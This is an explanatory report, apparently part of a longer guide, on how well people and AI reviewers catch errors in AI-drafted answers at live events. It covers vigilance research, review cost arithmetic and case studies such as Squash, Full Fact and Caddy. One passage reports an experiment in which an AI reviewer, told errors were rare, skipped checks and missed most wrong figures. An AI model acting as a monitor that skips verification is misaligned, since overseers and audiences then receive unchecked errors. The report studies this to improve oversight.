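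Holding answers back lets through the fewest errors, but a late or missing answer can also do harm. If an employee has to choose a pension option by the end of a meeting, an answer that arrives 15 minutes after it is useless. The tool's design partly determines whether errors get through or answers are delayed. If every draft needs a click, as in Bambuser's shopping tool, unread drafts stay hidden and the moderator can keep up only by clicking faster.

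Software companies already have review queues that people can't keep up with. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026, output per engineer and pull requests per reviewer had both roughly doubled.

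Within months of the order, automated review came to cover more changes than human review did. Human reviewers also increasingly approved changes without comment, which suggests that their checks became less thorough.

The people who produce the most with AI may have their work reviewed the least. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the code changes that showed no sign of AI involvement. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, though this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among developers who ran fleets of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

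A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of later fixes, so quality didn't visibly decline. But engineers reverse only the mistakes they notice, and automated checks may have caught some of what people missed. Engineers can also undo a bad change after it goes live, but a moderator can't take back a wrong answer that the audience has already read.

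## Are errors harder to catch when the AI is rarely wrong?

A moderator with plenty of time may still miss wrong answers because there are so few of them. In image searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The same probably applies to reading AI answers, but few experiments have tested it with text. A more accurate AI should still mean fewer wrong answers on the screen. But when only 2% of its answers are wrong, a moderator can easily block more right answers than wrong ones.

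### Rare targets in images

In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

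The number of misses still fell as targets became rarer. At those rates, people searching 1,000 pictures would miss 35 of 500 targets, 16 of 100, or three of 10.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many of the misses were slips. Twenty people looked for a tool among up to 18 objects in each of 1,400 pictures. The researchers told them how rare the tools would be and warned them not to start answering "absent" automatically. Half the participants could also press a key to reverse their previous answer.

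| Pictures containing a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. A moderator who has approved 30 good drafts in a row could make the same slip. An undo button would help only if the moderation software waited a few seconds before publishing the draft.

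Participants in that experiment took less than three seconds per picture on average. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that slips would matter much to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) found a similar pattern among radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 mammograms with known outcomes, 50 of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Even with these, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12%.

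All six radiologists found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so rarity wasn't the only difference between the two settings. However, Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

### Reluctance to raise the alarm

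People could miss rare targets because they get worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people shifted strongly towards answering "absent" when targets were rare, with no reliable change in their ability to distinguish targets. By analogy, a moderator who has just approved 49 sound drafts may need stronger evidence of an error to reject the 50th.

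That reluctance also prevents some false rejections. Evans's radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though the difference could be due to chance. If both sets of rates held for 10,000 mammograms with 100 cancers, radiologists performing as they did in the laboratory would find 18 more cancers than in the clinic and raise about 690 more false alarms, or about 38 for each extra cancer. Many people would accept that to find a cancer, but few organisers would block 38 right answers to stop one that gives a wrong starting time.

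The laboratory results may overstate the effect for moderators. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and moderators rarely get that feedback. In some related sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way, counting more borderline items as the rare kind. A moderator who did this might reject a slightly vague draft late in a session after approving similar ones earlier.

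Lack of feedback doesn't reliably protect people from missing rare cases, though. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that, like Fleck and Mitroff's, gave no feedback. Students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average.

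Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate. If three moderators each independently have a 40% chance of catching an error, at least two of them will catch it only 35% of the time. Letting any one of them block an answer would raise the catch rate to 78%, but more correct answers would be rejected too.

### Attention during a long session

Attention also tends to fall the longer people monitor something, even if targets don't become rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that much of the research on this uses signals that vanish if nobody notices them, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A draft waiting in an approval queue doesn't vanish either. Research with vanishing signals applies more closely to a moderator watching a feed that the AI publishes by itself, where a bad item can scroll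 past.

Fleck and Mitroff's experiment helps to separate the effect of rarity from that of tiredness. It lasted about 80 minutes, and half of the participants were given the rarest targets first while the other half were given them last. The order made no systematic difference, so tiredness alone can't explain why people missed rare targets more often.

The two effects may still be connected, because people's minds wander when there is little to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task.

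People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for much of the difference in misses between rare and common targets. Dewis and colleagues think rarity probably also has some direct effect. A moderator checking 80 answers an hour from an AI that is wrong 2% of the time would encounter one or two errors an hour, which leaves plenty of time for attention to drift.

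### From pictures to answers

All of these experiments used images or letter shapes. In the closest experiment on text, people handled 300 emails, some of them cyberattacks. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they were more common. But a malicious email may contain visible warning signs, while a wrong answer about pensions can read exactly like a right one. When errors are rare, moderators might therefore miss them mainly because they become less willing to open the pension plan and check.

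Some kinds of error can also be much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A moderator who regularly corrects dates may likewise miss a rare draft that leaves out a waiting period.

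Selective review makes errors more common for the moderator. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI was wrong on 12.3% of all sentences but 39.5% of those it left to people. Even when errors are common, people can still miss them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test on 122 low-confidence items, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. Showing people the AI's top two answers clearly helped on the items it had got right, but gave no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong.

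### Reviewers who believed the AI was reliable

A reviewer's belief about how often the AI is wrong can matter as much as the true rate. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested this with AI reviewers, not people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs drafted by another AI, each containing nine figures about three companies. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief.

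In each condition, 12 of the 40 briefs (30%) contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it made at least one lookup in every review and caught all 12 wrong figures. When Lijo told it that only 3% of drafts were faulty, it made no lookup in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed nine of the 12 wrong figures.

The instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. A full check therefore came to 27 minutes. At a 3% error rate, skipping the check would lose an average of only 18 minutes per brief, so skipping looked sensible. At the true rate of 30%, the average loss was 180 minutes.

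In a third condition, Lijo again gave the 3% figure but told the reviewer, a model, to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer labeled the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. It missed seven wrong figures in this condition. Across all three conditions, it corrected every wrong figure whose underlying data it looked up.

The experiment doesn't directly show how people would behave, since they may not do the arithmetic or believe the number. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations affect people's searches differently when those expectations come from experience rather than instructions. Schlicker and colleagues gave all participants the same 96% figure, so their study can't isolate the effect of such a claim. Still, an organiser who introduces a tool as "97% accurate" should have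 tested it on the kind of question the audience will ask.

Even a reviewer who knows the true error rate has reason to check less as the AI improves. Lijo models this with three quantities in minutes: κ, the average time needed to find an error that is present; *c*, the cost of an escaped error; and *R*, the time needed to fix one. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above

κ/(*c* − *R*).

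If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing one wastes 600 minutes, this limit is about 0.85%. In the model, a reviewer who spends the best amount of time on each draft leaves 0.85% of drafts wrong whenever the AI's error rate is above the limit. That reviewer checks each draft for about 12 minutes and catches 92% of errors when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but checks for about four minutes and catches 58% when it is wrong 2% of the time.

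A lower catch rate can therefore result from a sensible use of time. The model assumes that each extra minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last, and it leaves out false rejections. The AI reviewers didn't follow the model closely. When they knew the true rate, they nearly always checked either nothing or everything.

### When the AI is better than the person

A person can also make a good AI's output worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses the differences in standard deviations so that tests scored in different ways can be compared.

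On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a moderator does.

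One earlier study shows the pattern in two tasks, on both of which the AI alone was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and people using the AI were 69% accurate. In identifying birds, those figures were 81% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Newer AI hasn't removed the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, or 0.20 worse without the outlying experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though other features of those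 experiments may explain this correlation.

We can't tell from these averages whether a live event needs a moderator. Accuracy, one of the usual measures, gives equal weight to blocking a right answer and showing a wrong one on the screen. A moderator who lowers accuracy may still be worth having if showing wrong answers does much more harm than blocking right ones.

### How much worse a wrong answer has to be

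Suppose a moderator reviews 1,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong, and catches half of the 20 errors. If the moderator also blocks 3% of the 980 right answers, about 29 people don't get a correct answer that the AI had ready. Review then does more good than harm only if showing a wrong answer is more than about 2.9 times as harmful as blocking a right one.

In general, if *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* now stands for the catch rate and *f* is the share of right answers the moderator blocks, the break-even ratio is

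(1 − *e*) × *f* / (*e* × *c*).

The table keeps the catch rate at 50% and false rejections at 3%.

| AI's error rate | Wrong answers stopped per 1,000 | Right answers blocked per 1,000 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 27 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 25 | 29 | 1.1 |
| 2% | 10 | 29 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 30 | 5.9 |
| 0.2% | 1 | 30 | 30 |

If the catch rate also fell to 30% as errors became rarer, the ratio at a 1% error rate would be 9.9 instead of 5.9. But moderators may also block fewer right answers when errors are rare. If they blocked 1% of right answers instead of 3%, the ratio at a 2% error rate would fall from 2.9 to about 1.

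Whether people can recover from a mistake matters more than the size of the audience, because everyone who could be misled by a wrong answer could also have benefited from a right one. If the moderator blocks a correct answer about the pension plan, the employee will probably notice and can ask again or get a reply by email the next day. An employee who is wrongly told that part-time staff can't join may never apply, and may lose years of contributions. In that case, a wrong answer could easily do far more than 2.9 times as much harm as a missing one.

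If someone asks when the recording will be available, a wrong answer may do about as much harm as a blocked one, and review at these rates would do more harm than good. In a live shopping show, a wrong answer about a dress's colour might lead to a return, while a blocked answer might lose the sale. But a wrong answer about nuts in a food product could put someone in hospital. Blocking can be the worse mistake when people need the answer before the session ends. An organiser could therefore require approval for answers about eligibility, money and safety, and let the AI answer routine questions directly.

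The calculation leaves out the moderator's time. At 45 seconds each, checking 1,000 answers takes 12.5 hours, or 75 minutes for every wrong answer stopped. The calculation also assumes that a false rejection leaves the audience with no answer. If the moderator instead changes more than 10 of the 29 right answers to wrong ones, review adds more errors than it stops, so it can't be worthwhile however much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The 3% is also an assumption, and it could be too low, because the participants in Schlicker's experiment were less accurate than the AI when it was right 90% of the time.

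## What has happened where people checked AI output live?

People have checked AI output live at political debates, on advice lines and in online lessons. The published results cover the AI's accuracy, people's speed or how many of the AI's suggestions they accepted, but not what share of its errors they caught. None of these cases is a controlled test of a moderator at a live question session. The case closest to a public event is Squash, a system that Duke University's Reporters' Lab developed until 2021 to show fact-checks on screen while politicians spoke.

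### From a politician's sentence to the screen

Squash didn't judge for itself whether a claim was true. It looked for an article in which journalists had already checked a similar claim. Adair (2021), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact and co-directed the Duke lab, describes the steps in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*:

1. Squash sent clips of the live audio to Google Cloud, which converted them to text.
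2. ClaimBuster, a program from the University of Texas at Arlington, picked out the sentences that seemed to contain claims worth checking.
3. Squash compared those sentences with a database of published fact-checks.
4. When it found a match, a summary of the fact-check appeared on the screen for 15 seconds, with a rating such as "False".

The process took seconds, but it could go wrong at any step. When Tom Vilsack, a former governor of Iowa, described a powerful storm that had swept through the state, Google Cloud's transcript began "Armpit sweat through the last week". In the first test, Squash matched Donald Trump's remark about men walking on the moon with a fact-check about permits for building roads, because both contained the word "years".

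Duke ran its first live test during the 2019 State of the Union address. EdScoop, an education technology news site, reported that the results were sometimes confusing. Bass Connections' *Data and Technology Fact-Checking*, a page about the student team that worked on the project, puts the accuracy of that early version at 65–80%. If that is the share of matches that were right, a speech with 40 matches would have had 8 to 14 wrong ones. The figure describes Squash working alone, so it doesn't measure how many of those errors an editor caught.

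### What an editor could fix

By July 2020 the lab had decided that a person should make the final choice. Its lead technologist, Christopher Guess, built a tool called Gardener, which the team worked on during that summer's party conventions. According to Poynter, a journalism institute, Squash offered the editor three possible fact-checks for a claim. The editor could display one or reject them all.

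This decision was easier than the one most moderators face when they check an answer, because journalists had already researched the fact-check and the editor only had to decide whether it was about the same claim. An editor who has just heard Trump mention the moon can reject an article about road permits without looking anything up. Gardener is therefore a better guide to how people check an AI's sorting of questions than to how they check its answer about a pension plan.

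The lab published no catch rate in its main accounts of Gardener. Nieman Lab's *A lesson in automated journalism* (2020), by Adair and his co-director Mark Stencel, called the early tests promising, and Adair wrote a year later that the tool "helps a lot". Neither article reports how many bad matches the editors saw, how many of those they rejected, or how many good matches they rejected by mistake.

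Gardener also couldn't help when Squash found no matches. During a news conference by President Joe Biden, Squash found only two in more than an hour. The number of matches in a speech ranged from none for Andrew Yang, then a presidential candidate who had rarely been fact-checked, to several dozen for Trump. The database held about 60,000 fact-checks in 2020, but Guess told Poynter that only about a third were relevant to American politics. The team thought it needed dozens of fact-checks on a single candidate, over a broad range of topics, and few state or local politicians had that many.

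An editor could stop Squash from showing something wrong, but had nothing to display in response to a false claim that nobody had checked before. Writing a new fact-check during a speech was impractical, because manual fact-checking can take hours or even days, according to *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026).

Even a good match could mislead viewers. Each pop-up summarised an earlier article about a similar statement rather than checking what the politician had just said, so the lab labelled it "Related fact-check". In the 15 seconds it was on screen, the candidates might make two more claims. If Biden and Trump had just argued about immigration, viewers couldn't tell whose statement was "False". The editor could choose the fact-check in Gardener, but this confusion came from the screen's timing and layout.

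Viewers at home may also have had trouble keeping up because they weren't watching closely. In Duke Reporters' Lab's *Beyond the Red Couch* (2019), Guess says that people cook, look after children and play on their phones during a debate. An organiser could cause the same confusion by showing a correct answer after the discussion has moved on. For example, "No, not in the first six months" might be right for the part-time employee but wrong for whoever asked the next question.

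### When the people checking were busy

In an earlier project at the same lab, most of the claims an AI flagged were useless, and few led to published fact-checks. In 2018 the lab sent fact-checkers a daily email with 50 claims that ClaimBuster had scored as worth checking, half from CNN transcripts and half from Twitter. *The human touch in automated fact-checking* (Adair, Stencel and colleagues, 2019) reports that these emails led to 11 published fact-checks between January and August, six of them in the first several weeks.

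Fact-checkers said they got busier as the midterm elections approached and paid less attention to the emails. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, expected three-quarters of each email to be uninteresting, and tended not to open the emails when she was busy. In North Carolina, a journalist at the lab removed the irrelevant claims and wrote a short introduction to the rest. Reporters there seemed more responsive, but they also had more personal contact with the lab, and the comparison covered only about seven weeks.

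The fact-checkers were looking for stories rather than AI mistakes, and they could ignore the emails, whereas a moderator has to deal with the queue. Still, an organiser who sets a high confidence threshold should expect something similar. If most of the escalated answers turn out to be fine, the moderator may read them least carefully in the busiest part of the session.

### Live fact-checking in 2025 and 2026

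The British charity Full Fact uses AI to find claims but leaves the verdicts to people, according to its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025). During a debate, AI tools transcribe it and flag claims that politicians may be repeating. Between four and ten people usually work in a shared document. One enters each claim that might be worth checking, several others research the claims, and at least two editors decide what to publish and review the text.

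The team does much of its work beforehand. It keeps a document of claims it has already checked, with verdicts and sources, and by polling day in 2024 it was 22,785 words long. The document serves the same purpose as Squash's database, but the fact-checkers can adapt an old verdict to what the politician has just said.

During a televised debate of about an hour in June 2024, Full Fact published more than 20 posts, or only two to five per person if its team was the usual size. A moderator spending 45 seconds on each answer could check 80 in that time, but the fact-checkers also had to find the claims and write the verdicts. Organisers who expect one person to check every answer as carefully should allow for the difference in staffing.

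Full Fact's team also listens to the debate itself, so the person entering claims can still notice a repeated claim that the AI fails to flag. A moderator who sees only escalated answers can't catch errors in the others. Full Fact doesn't say how often its AI tools miss a claim or how often its staff notice when they do.

More than 40 fact-checking organisations in over 30 countries have used Full Fact's tools, according to a 2025 newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network. In Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking*, eight organisations say the tools let them extract claims in under an hour. That figure measures speed, and fact-checkers are still responsible for reviewing what the tools produce.

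Other systems judge the claims themselves, so a reviewer has a harder job than Gardener's editor had. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes one that transcribes live audio, searches the web and labels each claim as supported or disputed within seconds. In the first American presidential debate of 2024, it found all 30 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Its verdicts mostly agreed with PolitiFact's, scoring 87 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

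However, LiveFC labelled 691 claims in that debate, so the comparison covers only about 4% of its verdicts. A person checking all 691 during a 90-minute debate would have had less than eight seconds for each. Danish fact-checkers also tried the system during the European Parliament election of June 2024. V and Setty report that LiveFC found important claims that would otherwise have been missed, but they don't report whether the fact-checkers caught its wrong verdicts.

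AI systems can now do far more of the research. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an AI agent to check 82 photographs from the social network X overnight and reading the results in the morning. Caulfield, who has built automated fact-checkers for eight years, judged the checks better than one person in a thousand could produce. Arya and colleagues compared their own system with seven professional fact-checkers on 174 claims less than 24 hours old.

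Both systems take hours rather than seconds, but they can research claims that nobody has checked before, so faster versions could solve Squash's shortage of fact-checks. An editor would then have to decide whether a new verdict was true, not just whether an old one was relevant. This would make the job harder in the same way that moderating answers is harder than moderating questions.

Reports on two recent cases of live fact-checking mention only people, not AI. In October 2026, PolitiFact arranged to check a debate between Senate candidates in Maine in real time with a local television station, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Moldova's public broadcaster gave its experts more time during the election debates of September 2025. Radio Moldova's *Fact-checking at the heart of Moldova 1's election debates* says that they would check statements as the candidates spoke and analyse them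 in a separate live session. An organiser could likewise keep difficult pension questions for the end of the meeting to give the moderator time to look up the answers.

### Correcting a live transcript

Checking a live transcript is a different task because the checker can hear what the text should say. In 2016 the American radio network NPR published a running transcript of a presidential debate and added fact-checks as the candidates spoke. Adweek's *How NPR's Debate Night Fact-Check Went Down* reports that an outside service produced the transcript automatically and NPR staff proofread it. About 30 people worked on the whole operation.

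Adweek doesn't report the delay or how many errors were left in the transcript. The proofreaders could compare the text with a voice, as could the medical transcriptionists who removed 91% of serious errors. But the transcriptionists could replay a difficult passage, while someone who does that when correcting live subtitles or a live translation falls behind the speaker. People correcting live subtitles therefore probably remove less than 91% of serious errors.

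### Supervisors on an advice line

Staff on advice lines do something much closer to a moderator's job. Caddy, an assistant that the charity Citizens Advice developed with the British government's AI team, sends its answers to a person first. In the usual handover from a chatbot, by contrast, the person takes over the conversation after any mistakes have already reached the customer.

*Building Caddy* (2025), from the Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations (SCVO), describes how Caddy is used. When a client contacts an adviser, the adviser puts the question to Caddy, which drafts an answer from trusted sources such as the government's website. A supervisor then reviews the draft. If the supervisor approves it, the adviser receives it and uses it to help the client. *Introducing Caddy* explains that if the supervisor does not approve it, the adviser sees only the supervisor's comments.

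Like a moderator, the supervisor has to judge a drafted answer while someone waits for it. But the adviser may still question a wrong answer that the supervisor approves. If the adviser doesn't catch the error, it misleads one client rather than a whole audience.

Citizens Advice tested Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks. According to Stanford Law School, supervisors approved 80% of the answers, and response times fell from 10 minutes to four. Four minutes is a realistic delay for a live session. It is the average wait in the earlier queueing model when a moderator takes 45 seconds per answer and receives 65 answers an hour.

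The supervisors approved 80% of Caddy's answers. That equals Caddy's accuracy only if they made no mistakes, or if they approved exactly as many wrong answers as they rejected right ones. Stanford Law School concludes from the 80% that Caddy was right eight times out of ten, but many different catch rates could produce the same figure. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 answers, with 800 approved each time.

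| Wrong answers from the AI | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Catch rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 300 | 200 | 0 | 67% | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 50% | 50 |

The pilot's results come from more than 1,000 calls, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. More calls would make the 80% more precise, but to tell which row of the table is closest to the truth, someone has to find out which answers were right.

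GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, answers the public directly. In one of the pilots described in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), people scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers afterwards. Such scores can show how often an AI is wrong, but not how reliably moderators catch its errors, because no moderator checked the answers before users saw them. Scoring a sample of Caddy's approved answers in the same way would show how many errors the supervisors had missed.

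Reviewers also need to know enough to recognise a wrong answer, which limits where these tools can save time. The digital agency dxw tested AI help for staff who answer queries at England's Department for Education. In *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), dxw says that the AI won't save time on simple questions staff can already answer accurately from memory, and that users must be able to recognise inaccurate answers. The tool is therefore most useful when staff don't have the answer ready, but that is also when they are least likely to spot a mistake without looking it up.

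### Tutors approving messages in a chat

The closest match to a moderator approving drafts is a trial in British classrooms, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Tutors on the learning platform Eedi supervised LearnLM, a Google AI model for teaching. LearnLM drafted messages to students, and a tutor could approve, edit or completely rewrite each one.

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages during the trial, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged. They altered or replaced the other 926. The most common edit changed a single character. Most of the smallest edits removed an emoji or adjusted the style, so an organiser can't count them as errors caught.

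The researchers classified every changed draft by the tutor's apparent reason for changing it. This classification is more informative than Caddy's approval rate because it can separate corrections from changes made for taste. But calculating a catch rate would also require counting the errors in the 2,691 unchanged messages.

Like pension moderators, the tutors handled a stream of short drafts and could approve one much more easily than rewrite it. But the tutors could read the student's earlier messages, which would help them notice a reply that didn't fit. A pension moderator often sees a single question with no background. A tutor who approves a bad hint may also be able to correct it in the next message, while a moderator may never hear from the employee again.

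### Doctors and teachers with more time

People treated AI drafts differently in two services where nobody expected an answer within minutes. In New York, 75 health professionals at a large health system received AI drafts for their replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Changes to the AI's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%.

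These professionals used a much smaller share of drafts than the tutors, who accepted 74.4% unchanged, or the supervisors, who approved 80%, but not necessarily because more of the drafts were wrong. Doctors preferred shorter drafts, and support staff preferred more sympathetic ones. The AI also wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The data came from computer logs, which recorded what people did with a draft but not whether it was correct.

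Replies went out 6.76% faster with the drafts, although staff needed slightly more steps to send them. The study is evidence that people will ignore drafts they don't like, but it can't show whether they would catch a dangerous one. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, where the researchers knew which replies were wrong, doctors missed two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Dodona, an online platform for learning to program, has a similar arrangement for students' questions. An AI drafts an answer, and a teacher reviews and edits it before the student sees it. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt tested the AI on 170 real questions from a Python course before they introduced it (*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, 2026).

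An expert wrote a reference answer to each question. A second AI then scored other answers from 0 to 5 on how well they covered the reference answer's main teaching points. The teachers' original answers, written during the course, averaged 2.92, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.34. Gemini scored at least 3 on 82% of the questions, compared with 65% for the teachers.

The gap is less certain than these figures suggest. The teachers had answered only 134 of the 170 questions, so the averages don't cover quite the same set. A single expert wrote all the reference answers, and the scoring AI matched an expert's score exactly only 55% of the time, though it was within one point 92% of the time. An answer can also score low because it left something out, even if it said nothing false. Dodona's tool uses an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also scored above the teachers.

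If the drafts are better than the teachers' usual answers, teachers could still improve them by changing only clear mistakes, but could make them worse by rewriting them freely, as often happened in experiments where the AI was more accurate than the person. The original answers came from teachers who were short of time and had no draft to start from, so their scores don't show how well the same teachers would review a draft. Van Mullem and colleagues leave the effect of review on accuracy to future research.

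## Which changes to the review help people catch more errors?

The most promising changes make drafts quicker to check or make doubtful drafts easier to stop. In one set of experiments, quoted evidence made reviewers more accurate, but adding the AI's verdict and reasoning made them miss more of its errors. Warnings and rules that make people decide before they see the AI's answer have each worked in some experiments and failed in others. Several of these experiments gave people minutes for each item, so organisers of live events also need to consider how many seconds each change would add.

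### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A moderation tool can run a separate AI fact-check on each draft and show the moderator the result. Jain and colleagues tested which parts of such a check help. They split raters into ten groups of about 72 people and compared them on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence scores from the AI fact-checker. One group worked unaided. Each of the others saw a different selection from the fact-checker's search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence score. The table shows how often individual raters were right in five of the groups.

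| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except the confidence score | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

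The 45% can be calculated from the other two figures in its row and the fact-checker's accuracy of 60.5%. One chart in the paper shows 69.3% for the unaided group, but 67.3% fits the breakdown better.

Only the quotations produced a statistically significant gain in overall accuracy (p = 0.023), and with nine comparisons even that could be chance. The gain came mostly from sentences the fact-checker got right. Unaided raters wrongly disagreed with it on 28.7% of those sentences, compared with 20.7% for raters who saw the quotations. On the sentences it got wrong, the small rise from 61.5% to 64.0% could easily be chance.

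The full output helped raters most when the fact-checker was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. At these rates, a rater working alone would correct about 68 of the fact-checker's 111 errors, a rater shown the quotations 71, and a rater shown everything but the confidence score only 50. This happened even though the screen warned raters that the fact-check could be misleading.

A moderation tool should therefore show the relevant passage of the pension plan beside the draft, without a label such as "Verified, 95%". It should also show the surrounding text, because an AI that missed the rule about part-time staff may quote only the sentence about the starting date.

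Every form of help slowed the raters down, and search results alone slowed them most. A moderator who receives the right passage from a single document might save time, because they would have less to search. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem alone. A quoted sentence about the waiting period could be easy enough to check, but three paragraphs of reasoning probably wouldn't be.

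Jain and colleagues repeated the test of quotations with 264 people and took a majority vote on each sentence they reviewed. Those votes, combined with the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences, were 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% for the unaided majority and 87.7% for the AI alone. The unaided majority gave about 205 wrong verdicts and the combination about 168, including 125 AI errors on sentences that no person reviewed. This round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

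By the last round, unaided raters got 74.1% of the escalated sentences right, up from 67.3%, and quotations no longer reliably improved accuracy. Raters who saw the full output with its confidence score did worse than unaided ones, at 70.0%. Practice had therefore improved accuracy about as much as the best display had earlier, though the raters who came back may have been the more capable ones. An organiser might show quotations to volunteers who moderate once a year, and test whether the quotations still help people who moderate every week.

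### Making it easy to reject a draft

In an experiment with emissions figures, Beck and colleagues found that requiring people to supply a correction made them accept more of the AI's mistakes, but also reject fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for who took part.

A one-click "reject" button should therefore block more wrong answers, but also more right ones. That tradeoff makes more sense for a question about eligibility than for one about when the recording will be available. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people judge the AI's suggestions and another write the corrections. At the pension meeting, the moderator could click once to hold a draft while a colleague from the benefits department rewrites it. This takes less of the moderator's time but requires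 a second person.

Making the button easier to use doesn't help people who lack the knowledge to recognise an error. Participants caught 82% of errors in which the AI had apparently misread a digit and about 77% of those in which it had taken a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. They spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so an organiser couldn't have used their hesitation to find the errors.

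Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay if they judged at least 80% of their sentences correctly, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its errors.

### Choosing a sceptical moderator

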